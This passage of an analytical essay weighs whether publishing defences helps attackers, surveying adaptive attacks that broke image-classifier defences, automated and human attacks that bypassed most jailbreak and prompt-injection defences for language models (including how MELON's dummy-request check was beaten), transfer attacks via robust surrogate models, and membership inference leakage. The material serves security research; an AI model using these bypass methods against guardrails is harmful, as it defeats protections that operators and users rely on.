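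Sometimes the defenders' published results showed that their tests were faulty. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% when the adversarial examples were made using another model. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack had to be faulty. A better white-box attack cut accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

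### Thirteen defences that their builders had tested

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own builders. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, read each paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code and built their own attacks. All thirteen turned out weaker than reported. These five were tested on the same set of small photographs:

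| Defence | What guided the attack | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All: keeps only the strongest activations in each layer | Gradients are valid only over tiny distances, so the attacker averages them over thousands of nearby points | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes: several networks answer different yes-or-no questions | A needless calculation in the code makes the gradients unstable | 57% | under 5% |
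| Ensemble diversity: trains several networks to differ in their answers | The builders' attack took only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference: blends the input with other images and averages the answers | The builders averaged the results of failed attacks instead of the gradients | about 57% | 44% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, one for each class | The builders' attack pursued an aim that didn't match a successful attack | 55% | 37% |

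Only the first entry depends on the central idea of the defence. The second depends on a detail of the code, and the other three depend on mistakes in the builders' tests. Against ensemble diversity, Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size of a standard attack, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps lowered accuracy to 10%, and repeated runs and a second standard attack lowered it further. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence could have achieved much of this by trying different settings and running the attack for longer.

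The published results for the error-correcting defence were again suspect. The defence reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to half its full range. That is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, so no classifier choosing among ten classes could really do that well. The builders had cited the graph of these results as evidence that their defence didn't hide gradients.

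One defence, built from models that learn to generate images, took almost no effort to break. It was so erratic that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences fall into four groups: extra instructions in the model's prompt, training on examples of attacks, guardrails, and checks that depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often measured with a fixed list of old attacks. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

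The researchers used four methods, choosing whichever seemed likely to work against each defence: following gradients, training a language model to write attacks by rewarding successful ones, having a language model improve attacks over many rounds, and running a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attack success rate rose from about 1% to more than 95% against two defences based on extra instructions, and from 2% to 96% against one based on training. Three of the four guardrails let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

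The attackers had different information about each group of defences. The model trained by reward received the methodology section of each paper whose defence it attacked, but Nasr and colleagues don't report how well it would have done without that section. Against the guardrails, the attacker saw the guardrail's score and verdict after every attempt. This feedback was apparently enough without a published design, because attacks got through more than 90% of the time when Google's proprietary guardrail, Model Armor, protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the defences based on extra instructions, the successful attacks were of the same kinds that worked on undefended models, so knowing about the defence probably made little difference.

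Tests of a defence called MELON compared attacks made with and without knowledge of how it works. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the material it was reading, and MELON raises an alarm. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the dummy request. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and code, so the share of failed attacks fell from 24% to 5%. This supports premise 3, although most attacks succeeded even without the knowledge.

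The human contestants were not told which defences they faced, or whether there were any, but they still beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Some defended systems were harder for people to attack. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of their attempts worked without MELON and 0.4% with it.

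The results also varied. On GPT-5 Mini, one of the defences based on extra instructions cut the automated search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would remove such differences, but they didn't test this. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for current ones.

### Defences that held up

Knowing how a defence works is not always enough to break it. Adversarial training has withstood attacks despite being among the most thoroughly documented defences in the field. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences, including Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with the original claim. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it becomes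 impractical for large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of language-model defences because their attacks were bound to fail against it in most of the chosen scenarios. In these systems, the model fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so nothing in that material can change the plan. Publishing this design gives attackers little help, but the design works only for tasks that the model can plan in advance.

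Results are similarly mixed for defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in a scene to mislead software that detects objects. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences against attackers who know exactly how the defences work. One defence, PAD, remained robust, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass. One reason the paper gives is that some defences target properties a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who removes those properties to escape the defence also weakens the patch.

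In model inversion, a type of privacy attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct what a model's training data looked like. One defence erases random parts of the training images. Its builders told attackers which parts were erased, but *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) recounts that this didn't help the attackers.

Test results deserve some caution when they come only from the people who built the defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that a new defence keeps its performance against two adaptive attacks, but most of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had come with similar reports.

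### The case for breaking defences in public

Defenders who favour publication reply that the breaks helped them by exposing weak defences before anyone relied on them. A defence that fails under a competent attack was already weak when its paper came out. Tramèr and colleagues said they didn't believe that any deployed system depended on the thirteen defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their results would be more dangerous than publishing them, because companies would deploy defences that only appear to work.

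There is strong evidence for premise 6, that builders miss flaws in their own work. Nearly every team in the 2020 study had tried to break its own defence and failed. The study of model inversion describes builders who came especially close to finding a weakness in their defence. They tried a faster search and a different loss function against it, but never both in the same attack, and the combination exposed the weakness. An outsider needs a full description of the defence to find a weakness like that.

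Outsiders also found parts of a defence that were worth keeping. One of the thirteen defences deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues broke it, but they also noticed that the underlying network resisted attacks slightly even without the deletion step, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. The resistance apparently came from training on damaged images. Researchers would not have learned this from a secret test that showed only that the defence was broken.

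The evidence for premise 7, that defenders act on the findings, is more mixed. The share of defences whose builders tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Builders of new systems still cite the lesson that defences need such tests. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on protecting language models that look up documents, publishes its full detectors, including their thresholds, so that others can test them against informed attackers. But when research moved to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many teams went back to fixed lists of old attacks, so a published lesson evidently doesn't carry over to a new field by itself. Nasr and colleagues judge that language-model defences are tested worse than image defences were a decade earlier.

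Publishing this research can also help attackers. Athalye and colleagues released the code for their attacks, and by 2020 Tramèr and colleagues could break thirteen new defences using only existing techniques. Attackers could download the same tools. The argument about timing is also weaker for the 2025 study, because Model Armor is a commercial product that customers can already use.

### The missing comparison group

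These studies are good evidence that particular defences were weak, but much poorer evidence about how much publication helped attackers, because almost all of them measure only the success rate of attackers who had the paper. An experiment on the effect of publication would give the paper to half of a group of equally skilled attackers and compare the two halves. Suppose the half with the paper succeeded 95% of the time. Publication would have added five percentage points if the other half succeeded 90% of the time, and 75 points if it succeeded 20% of the time.

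The difference between a defence's original test results and the results of later attacks mostly reflects the attackers' skill and effort, not extra information. The defences' own builders ran the original tests, and they knew everything about the defences. The later attackers knew no more than the builders, and often less, but they had more experience with attacks. They also had a stronger reason to succeed, since a team that breaks its own defence has no paper to publish. The jump from 0.45% to 96.4% against defensive distillation, for example, should not be credited to knowledge of the temperature.

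Two details come closer to the missing comparison between attackers who know about a defence and attackers who don't, but they conflict. One detector in the 2018 study, which looked for inputs unusually far from their neighbours, failed even against attackers who didn't know it existed. The builders of another defence, which pieces images together from patches of clean photographs, suggested that it might be stronger if attackers lacked full information about the process. Athalye and colleagues reported this suggestion but didn't test it.

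AutoAttack is a program that runs a fixed set of strong attacks without adjusting them to the target. It had covered four of the thirteen defences from 2020, and against two of them it succeeded only partly, while Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attacks succeeded completely. Studying the defence seems to have helped in those two cases, but Tramèr and colleagues were also among the most experienced attackers in the field.

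The experiments also don't measure how much effort an attack takes, although premise 3 covers attacks that become easier as well as attacks that succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. That is a sensible way to test a defence, but it can't show how much work an attacker saves by reading the paper.

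Most of the image studies also gave attackers the model's parameters along with the description of the defence, so they can't show how much the description helped on its own. Tests that withhold the parameters could help, but *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes adaptive attacks under black-box conditions as largely unexplored. It also shows that adaptive attacks can get past recent defences against attackers who rely on queries.

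## Robust models as tools for attacking other models

When researchers release a trained model along with a defence, attackers can use that model as a surrogate to attack other people's systems. Surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples (robust models) usually work better than those trained without that aim (standard models) when the target is also robust, but researchers have reported conflicting results for standard targets.

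### Why robust models can make good surrogates

An adversarial example made on a surrogate also fools the target if both models' losses rise in mostly the same directions. In Goodfellow and colleagues' picture of weighted sums, an attacker who knows the target's weights can shift the sum by ε*mn* (the change per pixel times the average weight times the number of pixels). An attacker who takes the directions from a surrogate gets some of them wrong. If a share *a* of the directions is right for the target, and the target's weights are as large for the wrong ones as for the right ones, the shift is

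$$\varepsilon m n\,(2a-1)$$

If an attack gets the direction of change right for only half the pixels, which is no better than guessing, it has no effect. At 55% it has a tenth of its full effect, and at 75% it has half. A photograph has so many pixels that a tenth may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Adversarial training seems to increase this agreement between robust models. A small change to the pixels can easily disturb a faint texture, so a network that relies on such textures does badly in adversarial training. Different networks therefore learn to rely on larger features, such as an animal's shape, which are much the same for all of them. Awad and colleagues made pictures of the pixels that influenced a network most. For an ostrich, the robust version of the network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background.

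Larger measurements support what those few pictures suggest. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the designs were very different. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mapped which pixels each classifier was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of robust classifiers resembled each other, but those of two standard classifiers, or of a standard and a robust one, had almost nothing in common.

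### Earlier work on slightly robust surrogates

In 2017, the developers of a defence called Cascade noticed that adversarial examples transferred better between adversarially trained networks, but they used the observation only to build their defence. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues advised anyone testing a new defence to try transfer attacks from a strong adversarially trained model.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that a little adversarial training could be enough to make a surrogate useful for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the effect as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. If the surrogate is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes slowly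 as the image changes, the attack is less likely to depend on the surrogate's quirks. Mild adversarial training makes a network smoother. Stronger training can make its gradients so much less similar to a standard target's that the extra smoothness doesn't compensate, so on this account the best surrogate for a standard target is only slightly robust.

### Thirty-six architectures at a large budget

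Awad and colleagues collected 36 network designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Testing all 72 models against each other would have taken more than 5,000 pairs, so they chose a subset. They used small networks of four designs as surrogates and large networks of eight designs as targets. Including both versions of each network, this gave 8 surrogates and 16 targets.

On each surrogate, they altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 of the brightness range per pixel. They used an attack called momentum integrated gradients (MIG). An ordinary attack uses the gradient at the image itself, whereas MIG averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. The importance of pixel $i$ in image $x$ is approximately

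$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial f\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}x\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f$ is the model's output. The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of this value, combined with the values from earlier steps. Awad and colleagues chose it because it transfers well between different kinds of network.

The table shows the targets' average accuracy. The row without an attack is the average of the figures they give for the individual targets.

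| | Robust target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Standard surrogate | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Robust surrogate | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Switching to a robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 percentage points and of standard targets by about 6. Awad and colleagues conclude that robust models share a weakness and are especially fragile when attacked through one another. How much more fragile they are depends on the measure. Attacks using robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by just over 50 points. Because robust targets started from a lower accuracy, this drop was about 80% of their original accuracy, compared with about 66% for standard targets.

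The robust surrogate did better in all 32 pairings with a robust target and in 27 of the 32 with a standard one. In four of the five exceptions, the surrogate and target had related designs. For example, attacks made with a small standard DenseNet reduced a larger standard DenseNet's accuracy to 8.45%, while attacks made with the robust version of the small DenseNet reduced it to 11.95%. An attacker who knew the target's design might therefore prefer a standard surrogate, but attackers often don't know the design.

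### Nine attacks at smaller budgets

Another experiment used smaller changes to the images and many more models. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks using 181 models, 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models that anyone can download. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

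In a shorter version for the AAMAS 2026 conference, Fenaux and colleagues give averages over the nine attacks. Their "accuracy degradation" is the error rate under attack, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. The increase caused by the attack is in brackets.

| Target | Surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 32.3% (+4.0) | 20.4% (+8.1) |
| Robust | Standard | 30.0% (+1.7) | 14.8% (+2.5) |
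| Standard | Robust | 31.3% (+7.1) | 25.3% (+19.3) |
| Standard | Standard | 57.4% (+33.3) | 77.4% (+71.4) |

Against robust targets, robust surrogates did more than twice as much damage as standard surrogates on ImageNet and three times as much on CIFAR-10, though the damage remained small. Against standard targets, they were far less effective than standard surrogates. Among robust surrogates, greater robustness made little consistent difference. Across ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, from the weakest to the strongest, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success against other robust models lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack.

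### Is it worth hiding that a model has a defence?

These results give the attacker a reason to find out whether the target is robust. Fenaux and colleagues measure how much that knowledge is worth by treating the situation as a game. The defender deploys a standard or a robust model, the attacker picks a standard or a robust surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. The averaged ImageNet figures give this game:

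| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Robust surrogate | 31.3 | 32.3 |

Suppose the defender has to reveal whether the deployed model is standard or robust. The attacker then uses a surrogate of the same type, and gets 57.4 against a standard model and 32.3 against a robust one. The defender therefore deploys the robust model.

If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes deploying the standard model. Let *q* be the probability that the target is robust. The attacker can then expect

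$$57.4(1-q) + 30.0q \quad\text{with a standard surrogate}$$

$$31.3(1-q) + 32.3q \quad\text{with a robust surrogate}$$

The defender minimises the larger of these by making them equal, which gives *q* ≈ 0.919 and an error rate of about 32.22. The attacker's best reply is to use a robust surrogate about 96% of the time. Knowing whether the target has a defence is therefore worth about 0.08 percentage points to this attacker.

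The gain is small because surprising the attacker helps the defender little. When the attacker expects a robust model and finds a standard one, the error rate is 31.3 instead of 32.3. To get that one-point reduction, the defender risks an error rate of 57.4 if the attacker uses a standard surrogate.

An attacker who would otherwise always use a standard surrogate gains nearly 30 times as much as a strategic attacker from learning that the target is robust. This attacker switches surrogates and raises the error rate from 30.0 to 32.3, a gain of 2.3 points. With the averaged CIFAR-10 figures, the robust model is the defender's better choice whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so a strategic attacker gains nothing from knowing that the target is robust. An attacker who would otherwise always use a standard surrogate gains 5.6 points.

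Fenaux and colleagues calculate a separate game for each attack instead of averaging first. The table shows their ImageNet results, with error rates rounded. The robust surrogate is the one with medium robustness.

| Attack | Standard target, standard surrogate | Standard target, robust surrogate | Robust target, standard surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate | Gain from knowing, in points |
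|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 71.1 | 33.4 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 0.32 |
| AutoAttack | 51.2 | 28.7 | 29.3 | 33.1 | 0.64 |
| BIA | 50.5 | 24.6 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 0 |
| CDTP | 63.2 | 25.6 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 0.02 |
| LGV | 63.1 | 55.0 | 30.3 | 30.9 | 0 |
| OPS | 68.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 0.29 |
| PGN | 65.7 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 36.0 | 0.35 |
| SSAH | 25.9 | 24.0 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 0 |
| VNI-FGSM | 58.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 0.34 |

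The reported average gain is 0.33 points on ImageNet and 0.46 on CIFAR-10, excluding attacks for which knowing made no difference. Including those attacks lowers the averages to about 0.22 and 0.25.

Most of the remaining difference from 0.08 comes from LGV, which works unusually well on standard targets even when the surrogate starts out robust. LGV first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate. Djilani and colleagues found that this removes the surrogate's robustness, as the retrained copies got every image wrong under direct attack. Leaving LGV out of the averages raises the gain in the worked game to about 0.3 points, close to the published figure.

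Against an attack as weak as SSAH, the defender does better with a standard model, because the defence lowers accuracy. Even without an attack, the robust ImageNet models misclassified 28.3% of images, compared with 24.2% for the standard models.

A real attacker can also choose among attacks. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, knowing about the defence gained the attacker 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. They also calculated that an attacker who can't use any robust surrogates loses 4.22 points on ImageNet and 12.58 on CIFAR-10. Having a robust surrogate therefore helps an attacker far more than knowing that the target is robust.

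Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding a defence can benefit security. This is true in their game, but the benefit against a strategic attacker is tiny. To get all of it, the defender must sometimes run an unprotected model, about one time in twelve in the worked example, which a hospital or a bank would have trouble justifying. Hiding the defence helps more against attackers who use standard surrogates out of habit, as the attackers in most published tests did. The game also covers only disclosure that a defence exists, the least informative kind, so it can't show what an attacker gains from an explanation of how the defence works.

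### Why the studies disagree about standard targets

Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates were about 6 points better than standard ones against standard ImageNet targets, while Fenaux and colleagues found them 26 points worse. Djilani and colleagues, who also allowed changes of up to 4/255, support the second finding. In their study, robust surrogates lowered the attack success rate against a standard network by 35.19 points on average, but raised it by 6.42 points against robust targets. The three studies differ in the size of the allowed change, the attack and the training of the surrogates, any of which could contribute to the disagreement.

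The budget probably matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues tested projected gradient descent with a budget of 16/255, examples made on a robust network fooled standard targets 78.5% of the time. At 4/255, examples made on another robust network fooled a standard network of the same design only 5.6% of the time. The different surrogates may explain part of the gap. But a smaller budget could plausibly lower the success rate, because a robust surrogate leads the attacker to alter large features of the image, and a small budget may not be enough to change them much. Wang and colleagues warn that a change of 16/255 can spoil an image for almost any classifier, so a high success rate at that size doesn't prove that two models share a weakness.

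The choice of attack can also make a standard surrogate look worse than it is. In the same tests at 16/255, projected gradient descent from a standard surrogate fooled other standard networks 6.2% of the time, so the robust surrogate looked far superior. OPS, an attack designed to transfer, fooled them 71.9% of the time from the same standard surrogate and 95.5% from another. Awad and colleagues based their conclusions on MIG alone, and the standard targets still classified a third of the images correctly when attacked from standard surrogates. A stronger attack might have removed the robust surrogates' advantage.

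The surrogates' training differed too. Awad and colleagues trained theirs to resist changes of only 2/255. Under direct attack at 4/255, their four robust surrogates classified between 7% and 14% of images correctly. Djilani and colleagues' main robust surrogate was much more robust. Slightly modified copies of it still classified about 52% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a more demanding test. Awad and colleagues may therefore have rediscovered the older result that slightly robust models make good surrogates for standard targets. But Fenaux and colleagues' data don't support this explanation. On standard ImageNet targets, the least robust of their three robust surrogates raised the error rate by 5.4 points and the most robust by 7.8. Three surrogates are too few to rule the explanation out, though, and the least robust may still have been more robust than those of Awad and colleagues.

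None of these studies varies the three factors one at a time. A useful experiment would be to train the same surrogates at 2/255 and 4/255, then attack the same targets at 4/255 and 16/255, using both MIG and OPS. For now, the smaller attack budget seems the better guide to attacks that people aren't supposed to notice. The larger one is relevant to attackers who don't need to hide the change, such as someone trying to get an illegal stream of a boxing match past a copyright detector.

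All these studies find that robust surrogates usually help against robust targets, so the disagreement doesn't extend to them. Nor does it make adversarial training a bad choice for the model's owner. In the averaged ImageNet figures, a robust model attacked with the better surrogate has an error rate of 32.3%, compared with 57.4% for a standard model. Djilani and colleagues' best attack on one of the strongest defended models succeeded only about 12.5% of the time, even with robust surrogates.

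### Public defences as stand-ins for private ones

A company may keep its defence private but use a type that researchers have described publicly. Wang and colleagues studied the risk this poses for purifiers, defences that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Some blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's changes.

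Researchers prepared adversarial examples using one small diffusion purifier as the surrogate, then tried them on eight other purifiers without querying them first. With changes of up to 4/255, the attacks succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time. An ordinary attack that ignored the purifier succeeded between 5% and 33% of the time. Against DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, the success rate rose from 6.0% with the ordinary attack to 63.6% with the surrogate.

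This comes close to comparing attackers who account for a type of defence with attackers who don't, and the difference is much larger than in the game about hidden defences. It is good evidence that knowing about a defence can make attacks succeed more often, but the attackers had the big advantage of full access to the classifier, which was the same behind every purifier. Against a private system, they would usually have to guess the classifier too. The choice of surrogate also mattered, since examples prepared with a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

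Transfer was much weaker between adversarially trained classifiers. At 4/255, transferred projected gradient descent attacks fooled robust targets 5.8% of the time on average, but even with full access, the attack fooled some of the same models only 14% to 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a model that answers questions about images, using different robust versions of the part that processes the image. Examples made on one version, FARE, fooled another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time. With full access to SimCLIP, the attack succeeded 12.8% of the time, so in this case the surrogate was nearly as good as the target itself.

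These results complicate the common suggestion that defenders should combine several defences and hide which one is in use. Fenaux and colleagues expect this to work best when attacks don't transfer well between the defences. Wang and colleagues argue that switching at random among defences with a shared weakness may give little protection, and that developers should try to make their defences' weaknesses differ. Few developers seem to check for such problems. Djilani and colleagues looked at the 20 leading ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of their developers had explored whether the design might help attackers with only black-box access.

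The added risk of releasing a robust model depends on what is already public. Fenaux and colleagues could use 89 robust models that anyone can download, and an attacker with enough computing power can train another by a published method. Withholding one more model of a familiar type would therefore do little to hinder attackers. It could matter more to withhold the first good example of a new type, especially if companies already use that type privately, but this would also keep the model from the people who need to test it.

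## Explanations of how a defence changes a model

A defence usually changes more about a model than its builders intend. Training a network to ignore small alterations to a photograph also affects which features it relies on and how much information it retains about its training data. The best argument for worrying about explanations is that publishing these side effects may show attackers a weak point the builders never considered.

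An explanation could let attackers use a weakness they would never have found alone. For the defender, this would be nearly as bad as adding a new weakness, which an explanation can't do to a model that is already trained. So it matters whether the weakness existed before the explanation, whether attackers could have found it by trial and error, and whether defenders used the explanation to repair it.

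### Three defences drawn as graphs

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues took a network that sorts images of breast tissue into cancer and non-cancer, defended it in three ways and drew what happened inside. Their graphs cover the final layers, which hold 770 of the network's 4,694 neurons. Each dot is a neuron and each line a connection. The colour of a dot shows the neuron's "impact" on the answer for one image:

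$$\text{impact} = \text{output} - \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of the $i$-th neuron in the previous layer, and $w_i$ is the weight of the connection from it. This is an odd measure of importance, because many networks use neurons that pass on a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. Whenever such a neuron is active, its impact equals a constant fixed during training, whatever the image. The number of neurons that take part in an answer is probably more informative than their colours.

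The first defence was a simple kind of adversarial training. The researchers made one set of adversarial examples and retrained the final layers on it, whereas Mądry and colleagues generate new examples throughout training. The second was an autoencoder, a small network that compresses data and rebuilds it, ideally removing the attacker's noise. The researchers tried putting it in front of the classifier and in the middle of it. The third was a detector that stores users' queries and looks for runs of similar images, since attackers often try many near-identical versions. When it finds such a run, it returns a wrong class so that the attacker thinks the attack has worked and stops too early.

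| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Old adversarial examples stopped | Change inside the final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | | |
| Adversarial training | 84.3% | 90% | Mostly in the first of these layers |
| Autoencoder in front | 70.0% | 70.5% | Fewer neurons take part in the first layer, more in the hidden layer |
| Autoencoder in the middle | 82.4% | 60.4% | More neurons take part in the first layer, no clear trend in the hidden layer |
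| Query detector | 85.1% | 0% | None, since it works alongside the network |

The detector caught 99.5% of attempts to build a new adversarial example, but the adversarially trained network offered little resistance to new ones.

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues also counted how often each neuron took part for each class, using 69,381 test images. Neuron 28 took part for 73% of the non-cancer images and 20% of the cancer images. During an attack on a non-cancer image, the neurons linked to non-cancer weakened and those linked to cancer strengthened. The researchers hope these findings will help defenders improve defences and build smaller detectors that monitor only the class-linked neurons. They don't discuss whether the findings could help attackers.

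A list of the neurons that an attack shifts probably couldn't help attackers much. An ordinary attack follows the gradient, so it already shifts those neurons without the list. An attacker who has the weights can make a new list in an afternoon, and one who doesn't has no use for the number 28, which doesn't carry over to another network. The list would matter more if someone built the smaller detector and published which neurons it monitors, because attackers with the weights could then look for alterations that don't affect those neurons. Keeping the list secret would be a weak protection, as it is for a guardrail's blocked phrases.

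The description of the detector, rather than the graphs, contains the most useful information for an attacker. A reader learns that the detector stops none of the adversarial examples prepared beforehand, which is a reason to prepare them on a surrogate model, and that a sudden success may be a trick. An attacker could discover the first fact by submitting a few such examples, but the second would be harder to guess.

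### How adversarial training reveals training data

A better-documented side effect concerns privacy. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as a photograph, and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' data, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there.

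Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They explain the leak roughly like this:

1. A large enough network can learn to resist alterations to nearly all of its training photographs. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 96% of them correctly under attack.
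2. Much of this resistance doesn't carry over to new photographs, of which the same network classified only 47% correctly under attack.
3. The network is therefore more confident, on average, about photographs from its training set. The attacker submits a photograph, looks at the confidence in the correct label, and guesses "training set" if it exceeds a threshold.

If half the photographs come from the training set, the share of correct guesses is

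$$A = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(m - n)$$

where $m$ is the share of training photographs that the attacker labels "training set" and $n$ is the share of other photographs that get the same label. Even a very crude rule works. Suppose the attacker alters each photograph adversarially and guesses "training set" whenever the network still classifies it correctly. With the unrounded CIFAR-10 figures, $m$ is 0.961 and $n$ is 0.466, so about 74.7% of the guesses are right. The corresponding rule for an undefended network, using unaltered photographs, gives only 52.5%, because that network classified 100% of the training photographs and 95% of the others correctly.

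Song and colleagues used confidence thresholds instead of this crude rule. Their generic attack used only the original photograph. The other attack, adapted to the defence, altered the photograph first and checked whether the confidence stayed high. The table shows the share of correct guesses, where 50% is chance.

| Photographs | Undefended network, generic attack | Adversarially trained network, generic attack | Adversarially trained network, defence-aware attack |
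|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 61.7% | 68.8% |

Further experiments support the explanation. The generic attack was right 74.9% of the time when Song and colleagues used adversarial versions of all the CIFAR-10 training photographs, but 67.2% when they used adversarial versions of only half. Training against larger alterations also increased the leak. Three defences with a mathematical guarantee were exceptions, but they fit the explanation too. They leaked almost nothing on the clothing photographs, apparently because the networks were too small to learn the training set well under such strict demands.

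### Did the explanation help the attacker?

The weakness existed before anyone explained it. The CIFAR-10 networks came from Mądry and colleagues, and other researchers had already proposed the generic attack, which needs no knowledge of the defence. An attacker who tried it on CIFAR-10 would have found nearly all of the leak. But on Yale Face it found less than half of the increase in leakage over the undefended network, and finding the rest required the defence-aware attack.

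This is one of the few direct comparisons between attackers who use knowledge of a defence and attackers who don't, and it supports premise 3, that publication makes attacks more successful or reduces the resources they need. Attackers who used this knowledge did better by 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 7 on Yale Face. But knowledge wasn't the only difference between the attacks. Altering the photographs requires gradients, which attackers without the parameters would have to estimate. The defence-aware attack also did worse than the generic one (64.2% against 67.2%) on a CIFAR-10 network trained with another kind of adversarial training, because that network didn't resist attacks well even on its own training photographs.

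Keeping the details secret would not have helped much either, because attackers didn't need to know the exact size of the changes used in training. For Yale Face networks trained against changes of 8/255, the attack worked best when set to 9/255 or 10/255.

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that knowing a target's training procedure did not improve membership inference, which is a further reason to doubt that such knowledge always helps attackers. The attacks' success consistently depended on the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data, and narrowing that gap made them less successful.

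The percentages in the table also often overstate the danger, because half of the photographs came from the training set. If an attacker has 10,000 photographs and only 100 come from the training set, the crude rule flags about 96 of those 100 and about 4,600 of the others. Only 2% of the photographs it flags are then from the training set.

Stronger attacks do better, and the best known is LiRA, which compares the target's confidence in a record with that of many similar models, some trained on the record and some not. Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, used it on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and found 20.3% of the training photographs while wrongly accusing 0.1% of the others. In the example, that is about 20 correct accusations and 10 false ones. But Jebreel (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, suggests that LiRA may be less dangerous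 in practice. Earlier tests often used overconfident models and set the threshold using data from the target that a real attacker usually lacks. Under more realistic conditions, the attack was less effective and its accusations were less reliable.

### Repairs that followed from the explanation

Song and colleagues used their explanation to test two repairs. One divides the network's raw scores by a constant, as defensive distillation does, so that its confidence varies less. This reduced the leak without changing any answers, but an attacker who sees all the probabilities and knows the constant could undo the division.

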